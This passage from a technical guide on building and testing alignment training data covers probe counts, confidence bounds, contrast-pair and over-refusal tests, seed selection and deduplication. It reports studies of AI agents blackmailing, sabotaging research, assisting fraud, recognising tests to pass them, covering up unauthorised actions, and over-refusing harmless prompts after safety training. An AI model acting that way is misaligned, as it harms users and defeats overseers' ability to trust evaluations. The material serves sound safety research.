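Suitable sources for the second step include real conversations, people who haven't read the seeds, a generator from a different developer, and reports of known failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the blackmail experiments with four other failures of frontier models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling, and coaching whistleblowers. A test suite built only around blackmail would include none of these.

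Probes also have to be believable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent.

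Few builders can do that, but they can remove obvious signs of a test. In the guidance for their own data, Kutasov and colleagues note that generated user messages tend to introduce the user by name, give far more background than a real person would, and arrange it too neatly. That guidance was for training prompts, but the same patterns could reveal that a probe is a test.

Errors need their own column because a careless script can count them as passes. *BMMS* (2026), which measures how well models comply with written policies, excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro because 544 of the 546 requests that reached it returned quota errors. A script that counted everything except a recorded violation as a pass would have given the model a nearly perfect score.

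### How many probes a cell needs

A cell without a recorded failure may simply have had too few probes. Suppose the model's true failure rate in a situation is p. If the probes are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The second line uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If 300 probes produce no failures, the builder can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. A single failure among the 300 raises that bound to about 1.6 percent. Testing 40 cells this way takes 12,000 probes.

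Most published tests are much smaller. *BMMS* collected 1,588 responses from each of its four main models. Spread over 40 cells, that would be about 40 responses per cell. Even if none of the responses in a cell failed, the test would only put that cell's failure rate below about 7 percent.

12,000 probes don't give 95 percent confidence about all 40 cells at once. If the true failure rate were 1 percent in every cell, about two of the 40 would show no failures by luck. To be 95 percent confident that all 40 bounds hold, the builder can allow each cell a 1-in-800 chance of error instead of 1 in 20. That takes about 670 probes per cell, or nearly 27,000 in total.

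Testing takes fewer probes if they are concentrated where failures matter most. Ten high-stakes cells with 300 probes each and 30 ordinary cells with 60 each take 4,800 probes in total, with failure rates bounded at 1 percent for each high-stakes cell and 5 percent for each ordinary one.

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly doesn't replace writing more prompts. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash writes ten test inputs for each behavior, and the researchers sample ten responses to each input. This suits their purpose of comparing training conditions on identical inputs, but it would be a weak safety test. If a model fails on only one phrasing in 20, there is a 60 percent chance that none of the ten inputs uses such a phrasing, however many responses the tester samples.

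The formula also assumes that the probes are a fair sample of the situation. Participants in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) revised a model's instructions and a set of test examples side by side. Of their 179 examples, 51.9 percent exposed a failure at some point, compared with 26.7 percent of 86 examples in the baseline condition. This is a good way to find failures, but the participants were looking for hard cases, so the 51.9 percent isn't an estimate of how often the model fails in use. A builder needs one set of probes for finding failures and a separate random set for estimating how often they occur.

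A language model that grades the responses adds its own error. If it misses one failure in five, finding no failures in 300 responses supports an upper bound of 1.25 percent on the failure rate, instead of 1 percent. The misses may also cluster in one kind of situation, where the bound would be much too low. People should therefore read a sample of the responses it passed in every important cell.

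### Tests that share the data's gaps

Running the training pipeline again and holding back the results for testing is the easiest way to get 12,000 probes, but those probes will miss the same situations the training data missed. Suppose people bring 40 equally common situations to an assistant, and the seeds cover 30 of them. The trained model behaves well in those 30 and fails half the time in the other ten, so its true failure rate is 12.5 percent. Probes generated from the same seeds fall only within the 30. After 9,000 of them without a failure, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent. Running more of these probes would lower the bound further but leave the other ten situations untested.

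New seeds don't fully prevent the test set from sharing the training data's gaps if the same generator writes both. A generator that rarely writes short, angry messages from teenagers will leave them out of both sets. A record of which seeds and generator produced each item can show that the two sets share a source, but only a source outside the pipeline can supply the missing messages.

In *PsychoSafe* (2026), an outside test revealed a weakness that the main evaluation had missed. The project fine-tuned models to refuse in a psychologically informed way, and its version of Qwen3.5-27B complied with almost no harmful requests in the main evaluation. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe contrast prompts that Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand, the fine-tuned model refused only 17.0 percent of the unsafe prompts, while the original model refused 59.0 percent. The researchers suggest that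 the fine-tuned model treated these prompts as outside the scope of what it had learned.

A builder can check for the same problem within a cell by running 300 probes from the pipeline and 300 from an outside source. If the model fails none of the pipeline's probes but 15 of the outside ones, the pipeline's probes are probably too easy or too close to the training data.

### More situations or better reasons

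The obvious remedy for a failed cell is to add training examples that look like the failed probes. Kutasov and colleagues tested this at Anthropic on the blackmail problem.

When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of the data meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless consisted of chats without tools. That had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but not for agents that could send emails and take other actions. Kutasov and colleagues now think this gap was largely responsible for the agents' misbehavior, because a model without relevant safety training falls back on what it learned in pretraining. As one piece of evidence, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Probes of an assistant sold under another name should therefore include that name.

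The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The "honeypots" in the table are scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal.

| Training data | Approximate size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Honeypots like the test, with the model declining | 30 million tokens | 15% |
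| Similar honeypots, with the model also explaining its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The 15 percent result is an example of a full cell that didn't fix the model. The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of the assistant turning down a temptation very similar to those in the test, but this removed only a third of the misbehavior. Training on better responses to the same kind of scenario removed most of it. They generated these responses with added instructions about ethics in the system prompt, then deleted the instructions before training. The pattern held when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so dataset size alone doesn't explain it.

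In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so the examples differ in kind from the test. Training on this dataset worked as well as training on the largest honeypot set, with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens, and gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misaligned behavior. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on held-out audit measures. This makes such training risky, because the test stops revealing the misalignment while most of it remains.

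Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AI systems acting well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. With a large, well-made set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the documents weren't written to resemble the test.

These results, and one ablation especially, suggest that giving better reasons helps more than covering more situations. In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent, though the users' dilemmas were the same. Leaving out the step that improved the prompts raised the rate only to 2 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

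More varied situations helped too. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the team added tool definitions and more elaborate system prompts to ordinary chat tasks and left the users' messages unchanged. Scores on the honeypot tests improved noticeably faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task. The gain was small, but the change took little effort and added a kind of variety that the original data almost entirely lacked.

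Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, sounds less encouraged in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The post also says that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

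The two accounts can be reconciled. Kutasov and colleagues report results for the best of many datasets, mostly on older and smaller models, and they acknowledge that their tests cover specific scenarios and a finite list of failures. Lindsey describes how alignment training often turns out. A laboratory can find advice data that also improves behavior in blackmail tests, even if most of its training generalizes only narrowly.

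Newer evidence supports the optimistic side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these tests covered failures that researchers had already described and could measure. They show that a fix can still work when the format changes, but not that it works in situations nobody had thought of.

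In cells where the data is plentiful and the model still fails, rewriting the responses so that they give the reasons will probably help more than adding another thousand similar examples. If the data lacks a whole dimension, such as tool use, some variety along that dimension is worth adding even if the examples are crude.

Neither remedy measures how far the training carries over to situations outside the training data. To measure that, the builder can keep ten of the 40 situations out of training and test the model on them with the same number of probes as the rest. These ten should be unlike the other 30. For example, an agent that finds fraud in a client's accounts is a poor choice if the training data includes an agent that finds fraud in a client's invoices. Once the builder trains on a failed probe or close copies of it, that probe no longer measures how far the training carries over,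 so each round of repairs needs new probes.

### When a model refuses the whole topic

Refusals show most clearly what happens when only one side of a distinction has enough data. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse to write political propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same political topics.

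The model wrote its own training responses, with an instruction to refuse each harmful prompt. WildGuard, a separate model that classifies requests and responses, checked whether it had refused. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 of 40,293 prompts (19.88 percent) produced no accepted refusal and were dropped from the data.

This creates a gap that no measure of wording would detect. The missing prompts are the ones the model went along with even when told to refuse, so they may be the examples it most needs. An earlier version of the pipeline didn't save the rejected prompts. Retrying with stronger instructions left only 79 prompts without a refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that the recovered prompts improved the model, so the benefit of closing this gap is still unproven.

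The other gap did far more visible damage. The table compares the untrained model with one trained on about 40,000 harmful prompts and their refusals, but no harmless prompts.

| | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion requests refused | 9.47 | 84.75 |
| Unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks | 26.26 | 0.14 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 2.00 | 74.00 |

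The first two rows show that training on politics almost eliminated unsafe responses on other subjects. The third row suggests this happened because the model had learned to refuse nearly anything that looked alarming. An auditor who saw only the first two rows would miss this and judge the training a success.

Adding harmless examples reduced the problem, and the source of the answers affected how much. With about 5,000 harmless prompts and answers from an outside dataset, the model refused 15.2 percent of the safe XSTest prompts. When the model wrote its own answers to nearly the same prompts and WildGuard verified the answers, the refusal rate fell to 5.2 percent, but unsafe responses increased modestly.

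The team also built 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about shooting in competitive games. The prompts span 18 types, but 11 of those types, including historical events, statistics and fictional characters, together make up less than 8 percent of the total. Reporting only that all 18 types are covered would hide how few prompts most of them have.

The most precise repair came from pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that its enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. López-Ávila and colleagues added the harmless prompts from about 5,000 such pairs to the refusal data and tested the model on 1,539 other pairs.

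Wrongful refusals fell from 32.94 to 4.16 percent, or from 507 prompts to 64. Correct refusals also fell, from 91.88 to 87.72 percent, so the model answered 64 more harmful requests. The training therefore removed about seven wrongful refusals for each additional harmful answer. That trade might be acceptable for a civics tutor but not for a public agency worried about propaganda.

In a matched comparison later in training, adding verified pair data cut wrongful refusals on the held-out pairs from 53.0 to 4.6 percent but left the XSTest figure unchanged at 13.2 percent. A builder who relied on XSTest would have concluded that the new data had no effect. In a second model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, wrongful refusals on the pairs fell from 82.0 percent to a still high 28.7 percent.

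The held-out pairs aren't fully independent of the training data. They come from an earlier version of the same pipeline that didn't control prompt length, and the team hasn't completed a check for near-duplicates between the two sets. WildGuard both filtered much of the training data and graded the test. If the program couldn't read a grade from WildGuard's output, it recorded a non-refusal, which counts as a success on a harmless prompt. The drop is much too large to come from chance differences between training runs, which reached 6.5 points at most on this measure. But it shows only that the model learned the distinction as this pipeline draws it. Pairs written by election officials or journalists would be a harder test.

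### Contrast-pair tests

XSTest (2023) contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and results from 2026 show why a report should include both sets. *IndicGuard* (2026), a safety project for Indian languages, reports that its model refused none of the safe prompts and calls this exceptional calibration, but the model complied with 41.33 percent of the unsafe prompts. *Safe Transformer* (2026), which adds an explicit safety switch to a model, has the opposite problem. With the switch on automatic, the model refused 99.5 percent of the unsafe prompts but answered only 32 percent of the safe ones. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to give a fixed refusal fell between these extremes. It refused 9.2 percent of the safe prompts and 76.0 percent of the unsafe ones.

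A stricter way to score such tests is to count a pair only when the model gets both halves right. A model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses nothing. López-Ávila and colleagues report the two sides separately, but their figures put limits on the pair score. Before the pair training, the model answered 67.06 percent of the harmless halves, so its pair score was at most 67.06 percent. Afterwards it answered 95.84 percent of the harmless halves and refused 87.72 percent of the harmful ones. The pair score is lowest if every mistake falls in a different pair, which gives 95.84 + 87.72 − 100 = 83.56 percent. The training therefore raised the pair score by at least 16.5 percentage points.

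Their 1,539 pairs are the closest current successor to XSTest for a product with its own rules. Almost any assistant should refuse XSTest's unsafe prompts, whereas a request for one-sided political argument may be acceptable in one product and forbidden in another. A builder can use the same method for a different rule, such as one about when an agent may forward a file, and have people outside the project write the pairs.

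For general use, *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) offers a broader replacement called XSB, with 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts in 12 types. It marks the words in each prompt that may trigger a refusal, so an auditor can see which ones the model reacts to. A companion set, MS-XSB, places the requests in conversations of several turns, which XSTest doesn't cover. But XSB has only 20 unsafe prompts of each type, so a model that refuses all 20 could still comply with up to 14 percent of such requests.

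## Choosing seeds and generating for the gaps

If rewording the prompt doesn't fill a gap, the builder needs different starting material or a different way of generating.

### Starting from real material

The most direct way to fill a gap in the seeds is to ask people who know the area to write some. In *SearchInstruct* (2025), a method for adapting models to specialist fields, domain experts wrote seeds using a guideline and a detailed taxonomy of subcategories. The guideline emphasized questions that are hard to generate from documents, such as those that call for subjective judgment, which make up much of alignment data.

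The main drawback is labor. Writing 20 seeds for each of 12 empty situations would take 40 hours at ten minutes a seed. The 20 seeds should differ from one another, since many rewrites of a few seeds gave weak results in the math experiments. Experts who work from the taxonomy will also write few seeds for anything that isn't on it.

Existing text can supply seeds with less effort. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which presents a family of Romanian-language models, examined about 500,000 candidate topics from Romanian web pages. A generator expanded the accepted topics into requests and answers in Romanian, so the data didn't depend on translation. But real topics can broaden the subjects in a dataset without broadening what people ask the model to do. The web topics didn't yield enough of certain types of task, so those had to be generated without seeds.

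Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, tried to get both from web pages. Given a page, a model describes a user with a reason to want help, then writes that user's request. For a page about thyroid nodules, for example, it described a medical researcher who wants to design a better diagnostic test. The prompts included worked examples based on about 29,000 real requests. The resulting dataset, SynthQuestions, has a million items.

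To test this grounding, the team trained models on 100,000 items generated with and without it. Training on the grounded data gave a score of 15.63 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 10.64 to 10.85 for the ungrounded data. On GSM8K, a math benchmark, the scores were 58.30 and 43.77 to 45.26. Much of the math gain came from adding documents about math and code. Without them, the GSM8K score was 50.34, while the AlpacaEval score barely changed.

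Grounding takes extra model calls for every item, and the selection steps also leave gaps. The team discarded conversations that weren't in English. They then scored requests on seven criteria, including specificity and technical accuracy, and dropped those that met fewer than three. A frightened teenager's one-line message would probably be dropped at this step. A safety classifier also flagged 4.32 percent of the dataset, mostly requests for specialized advice, and the team planned to remove potentially harmful content before release. Someone building safety data would want to keep such requests and give them good answers.

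### Mining existing datasets for rare seeds

Millions of instructions are already public, so a builder may find seeds for a thinly covered area by searching them. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, did this with a pool of about seven million. They used a language model to tag each instruction with the knowledge and skills it requires, then merged tags with the same meaning, which left 21,378 tags.

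The team then chose about 1.2 million seeds by four rules:

- The item has a rare tag. They took every item with a tag used fewer than 200 times, and 30 percent of those with a tag used 200 to 500 times.
- The item has more than four tags, so it combines several skills.
- A pretrained model predicts the item unusually badly.
- Fine-tuning improves the model's predictions on the item very little.

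A strong model rewrote these seeds into harder or more varied requests. In the last step, the team looked for weaknesses by giving test questions to a fine-tuned model. A stronger model compared the answers with reference answers, identified what was wrong and wrote new questions to train the missing skill. The finished dataset, Infinity Instruct Subject, has about 1.47 million items.

Llama-3-8B scored 36.22 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the dataset, compared with 22.92 for Meta's own chat version. This doesn't show how much the seed selection contributed, because the dataset's size and the strong models that wrote it may also have raised the score. In a fairer test, which used subsets of 20,000 items each, scores rose with both difficulty and coverage. Du and colleagues suggest that coverage may matter more at that size. They measured coverage by counting how many squares the items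 filled on a two-dimensional map of embeddings, a method that can hide gaps.

Infinity Instruct Subject scored 5.023 on a related measure of how evenly the items spread over the map, and Magpie, a dataset generated without seeds, scored 4.978. The scores are entropies, so the difference is equivalent to filling only 3 to 5 percent more squares evenly, depending on the base of the logarithm.

Tagging seven million items with a 72-billion-parameter model takes a lot of computation, but a builder with 10,000 items needs only 10,000 calls. A more serious problem is that the method can miss rare harms. The team treated tags with fewer than 100 uses as noise and deleted them, so a kind of harm that appears 60 times in seven million items would have had no tag. If both counts refer to the same pool, the rule for rare tags applied only to those with 100 to 199 uses.

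The test questions came from the same distribution as the seeds, so they couldn't reveal weaknesses in situations missing from the pool. Prismatic Synthesis, which fills sparse clusters, and feature-targeted synthesis, which depends on an anchor corpus, have the same limitation. A builder can keep the useful part of the method by drawing the test questions from another source, such as a topic tree like Simula's that experts have extended.

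### Changing what the generator tends to write

Chat training makes a model's output more uniform. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers sampled 50 completions for each of eight vague prompts. The chat model's topics were more concentrated than the pretrained model's in every domain.

In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), who are not the SynthQuestions team, used both a pretrained model and a chat model. The pretrained model writes a rough item from three examples, and the chat model corrects it, with instructions to keep the idea. In one case, the pretrained model wrote an ambiguous math problem with a wrong answer, and the chat model clarified the question and fixed the reasoning.

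The team checked coverage directly by generating 500 messages for 20 online newsgroups, letting each model choose the group. The pretrained model covered 19 of the 20, and the chat model covered 14. On three of four tasks, the pretrained model's items were also less alike than the chat model's, as measured by average embedding similarity. On the fourth, predicting the output of code, the pretrained model copied phrases from its examples and its items were more alike.

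Training results support the same conclusion. A small model scored 21.8 percent on GSM8K before training and 17.8 percent after training on 1,000 problems from the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. When GPT-4o refined the chat version's problems, the score was 30.8 percent, and when it refined problems from the pretrained version, the score was 35.8 percent. Refinement therefore accounts for most of the gain. Using the pretrained version adds the last five points, or 25 of the 500 test problems. The gap was similar when Llama was the refiner, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

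This method needs two model calls per item and access to a pretrained model, which providers of closed models rarely offer. If variety is the only goal, asking a model for several items in one response takes fewer calls. The average similarity of GPT-4o's emails fell from 0.574 when it wrote them separately to 0.363 when it wrote several in one response, close to the pretrained model's 0.350. But models trained on data from GPT-4o alone performed worse than those trained on BARE data on all four tasks the team compared.

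For alignment data, the refiner may create a new gap. A chat model told to make a request more realistic might also make it more polite or less harmful, which would remove the odd and alarming requests that the pretrained model wrote. A builder can check for this by labeling a sample of requests before and after refinement.

Another option is to use several generators, so that no single model's habits dominate. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025, *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*) fine-tuned Llama models on answers to Dolly's human-written questions. The answers came from either one model or four models of similar size.

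They first compared the models' answers with the human ones. Word diversity, computed as 100 × (1 − Self-BLEU), was 89.15 for people and 79.60 for models. The three model sizes each average above 80, so the 79.60 figure must come from some other calculation. Diversity of meaning, the average embedding distance between sentences, was 0.9713 for people and 0.9507 for models. This gap was much smaller, probably because people and models were answering the same questions. The models' answers were also about three times as long, which gives them more chances to overlap in wording.

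Models trained on answers from several sources kept a broader range of output and predicted human text better than those trained on a single source. The effect on safety was mixed. The small Llama models gave answers that were both harmful and well written to 39.4 percent of jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get around a model's safeguards). The single-source version, one of four, produced 36.3 percent of those answers, more than an equal share of 25 percent. But when larger models wrote the training answers for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, using several sources increased the number of dangerous answers. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that different models' answers may give conflicting signals about when to refuse. A builder who mixes generators should therefore apply one written policy to all refusals.

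The experiment varied which generators wrote the answers but kept the questions fixed, so it provides no evidence that using several generators would cover more situations. They may well produce the same ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to the same open-ended questions, and warned that combining models may not bring real diversity.

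Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that those figures exaggerate the problem. Answers to the same prompt have a median similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Some of the effect remained, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The newer study also had 15 models each write 50 metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of the responses compared time to a river, which is a plainer sign of shared habits. Changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of responses, so a builder should vary the prompts along with the generators.

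### Generating without seeds

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses no seeds. A chat model's input includes a marker that opens the user's turn. *Magpie* ends the input there, and the model continues with a plausible user request because it learned in training what follows that marker. The same model then answers the request.

The method is cheap. Generating a thousand items cost $0.12 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and $1.10 with a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with about $11 for a thousand instructions with Self-Instruct in 2022. It also works well on general benchmarks. Llama-3-8B scored 22.66 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on 300,000 filtered items from the smaller generator. It scored 7.21 after training on 100,000 items that the same generator wrote using the Self-Instruct method.

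Without seeds, the dataset covers whatever the model tends to generate. More than half of the items from the larger generator were requests for information, and less than 1 percent of the data was potentially harmful. The data also had little math. A model trained on 300,000 items scored 47.92 on GSM8K, while Meta's own chat model scored 71.72. Adding 150,000 items on math, code and reasoning raised the score to 63.08. To get those items, Xu and colleagues had to name the subjects in the generator's system prompt, which they could do only after someone had noticed the gap.

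Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) help explain where the coverage comes from. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, they prompted OLMo 2 in much the same way and found that many outputs were nearly identical to items in its published fine-tuning data. A dataset made this way is therefore partly a copy of an older one and is likely to have the same gaps.

Different models favor different subjects. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models neutral openings such as "Actually," and labeled what they wrote. Programming and math made up more than half of the output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, and law made up less than 0.2 percent. Religion made up 4.6 percent of the output from DeepSeek's models, compared with less than 0.05 percent for GPT-OSS. The study left out the chat markers that Magpie relies on, so these percentages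 may not hold for Magpie. Kwon and Zou also note that GPT-OSS isn't necessarily worse at law when someone asks about it, so a subject can be missing from seedless data even if the generator knows it well.

Variety across models is also limited. When researchers told 20 models to write about anything they wanted, the models' essays tended toward the same abstract keywords, according to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026).

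Seedless requests also tend to be easy. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of requests from 1 to 10. Magpie's seedless requests averaged 2.65, while *PiKa*'s, written for expert personas, averaged 7.39. Training on 30,000 *PiKa* items gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of 32.82, compared with 24.06 for 300,000 Magpie items. Yet Magpie's items were farther from their nearest neighbors in embedding space (0.598 against 0.497), so choosing by that distance would have favored the lower-scoring dataset.

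### A revised filter

Each of these methods produces repeats, so the builder still needs a filter. The following version keeps what the word-overlap filter does well and avoids its worst errors:

1. **Label first.** Record each item's cell and the type of response it calls for (help, refuse or defer). Give the two halves of a contrast pair a shared identifier.
2. **Remove near-copies.** Compare embeddings within each cell and response type, and drop the newer item when two are almost the same.
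3. **Cap each cell.** Once a cell is full, let a new item in only if it replaces a worse one.
4. **Exempt contrast pairs.** Never compare the two halves with each other. Compare whole pairs with other pairs, and keep or drop both halves together.
5. **Log every rejection.** Store the rejected text, the rule, the score, the item it matched, the seeds, the prompt and the generator's version.

Embeddings suit the second step because a copy with small edits can score low on text matching. Barbero and colleagues describe a generated multiple-choice question that matched a training item except for details such as the answer options. Its string similarity was 0.70, but its embedding similarity was 0.986. They counted items with an embedding similarity above 0.95 as copies, and estimated that string matching would have missed at least nine in ten of them.

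A cutoff of 0.95 is only a starting point with a different embedding model. SynthQuestions used 0.85 and kept one item from each group. That suits a search for varied topics, but it could treat requests that need different responses as duplicates. The builder should read about 100 pairs near the proposed cutoff before settling on it.

The cap reduces the share of requests that follow a common template. Suppose a generator writes 4,000 differently worded story requests and 30 questions about a child's fever. The old filter might keep most of both. A cap of 200 per cell would keep 200 story requests and all 30 fever questions, raising the fever questions' share from under 1 percent to 13 percent. SynthQuestions similarly takes the highest-scoring requests from each topic, but its topics come from the generated data instead of an outside reference.

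The log lets researchers compare rejection rates by seed. If the filter rejects 70 percent of one seed's descendants but 20 percent of other seeds' descendants, the generator may be repeating itself, or the subject's wording may be naturally formulaic. Reading 50 of the rejected items will usually show which.

### Dividing 10,000 new items

Suppose a builder can generate up to 10,000 new items and has a reference with 50 cells, 12 of them empty. Four of the empty cells are high-stakes, such as one for an agent with access to hospital records. Of the 38 filled cells, six are high-stakes and together hold 5 percent of the existing data. The table shows the number of new items per cell under three plans.

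| Cells | Proportional to existing data | Equal | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 empty, high-stakes | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| 8 empty, ordinary | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| 6 filled, high-stakes | 83 | 200 | 200 |
| 32 filled, ordinary | 297 | 200 | 100 |
| **Total for the empty cells** | **0** | **2,400** | **5,600** |

Allocating new items in proportion to the existing dataset reproduces its gaps exactly, which is roughly what happens when a builder runs the old pipeline for longer. Allocating in proportion to real use is better but may not help much. If the 12 empty cells account for 2 percent of real conversations, they get 200 items in total, or about 17 each.

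Equal allocation fills every cell but puts 7,600 items in cells that already have data. The risk-weighted plan assigns weights of 8, 3, 2 and 1 to the four types of cell. These weights are judgments about how much harm a failure would do and how little data exists, so the builder should write them down, with reasons, before generating anything.

How many items a cell needs also depends on how much the model learns from other cells. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured this for small classifiers that read a language model's activations. These classifiers are also called probes, but they aren't the test prompts of the previous section. They learned from synthetic examples to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that follow the user's instruction.

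Whether a classifier had to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies or instruction-following, half of the possible improvement on a single kind of conversation typically came from the first 7 to 11 examples of that kind. When the examples were a mixture of kinds, the same improvement took about as many examples for high-stakes situations, about twice as many for harmful replies, and about five times as many for instruction-following. Covering many kinds was therefore nearly redundant for high-stakes situations, where other kinds substituted well, but necessary for instruction-following.

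These numbers don't apply directly to fine-tuning, because recognizing a situation is easier than acting well in it. But a builder can use the same method as a quick check before spending the budget, by training a classifier on one cell to tell prompts that call for help from those that call for refusal, then testing it on another cell. In Checkervarty's version, the average score on other kinds of generated conversation was 0.98 for high-stakes situations and 0.80 for instruction-following, where 0.5 is chance. The two cells may be able to share a budget if the score is high, but each probably needs its own items if it is low.

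Generating the new items in stages is also safer. The first batch might be 50 items for each of the 12 empty cells, or 600 in total. After training and testing, some cells may already pass, and the builder can move their share of the remaining items to the cells that still fail. Small batches also limit the damage if the new items are poor.

### When to stop

A cell is finished when the trained model meets the cell's failure limit on outside test prompts, however few training items the cell holds. For a high-stakes cell, the limit might be no failures in 300 prompts.

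If the cell still fails, the builder can double the number of items in it and test again. If failures in 300 prompts fall from 40 to 12, the improvement is clear and another doubling may be worthwhile, but a fall from 12 to 9 could easily be chance. When doubling brings no clear improvement, more items of the same kind are unlikely to help. Rewriting the responses to explain the reasons may work better, as it did in Anthropic's blackmail experiments.

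A rising rejection rate is another signal. If the filter drops eight of every ten new items in a cell as near-copies, the generator can produce little that is new from that prompt and those seeds. The cell may still have gaps, so the next step is to change the seeds or the generator.

The builder can stop work on the whole dataset when every cell meets its limit and a fresh sample of real conversations contains few situations that fit no cell.

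### When narrow data is the right choice

Some products have a narrow purpose, and broad data would waste money or even make them worse. An assistant that only sells train tickets doesn't need examples about poetry or contract law. In the GoalCover experiment, a model summarized financial reports better after training on fewer, more relevant examples.

The builder should narrow the reference before measuring coverage against it. For the ticket assistant, the 50 cells might shrink to 15, covering subjects such as refunds, missed connections and disabled travelers. A few of the 15 should be at the edge of the product's purpose, because people will ask the assistant for things it shouldn't do, such as revealing another passenger's booking, and some will mention an emergency or thoughts of suicide on a railway platform.

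Narrow training can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects, as it did for the model that learned to refuse political persuasion. Schaffelder and Gatt found that fine-tuning Llama on Dolly's ordinary questions weakened its safeguards against harmful requests. So the ticket assistant's builder can leave most subjects out of the training data but should still test the finished model on them, including on harmful requests unrelated to trains.
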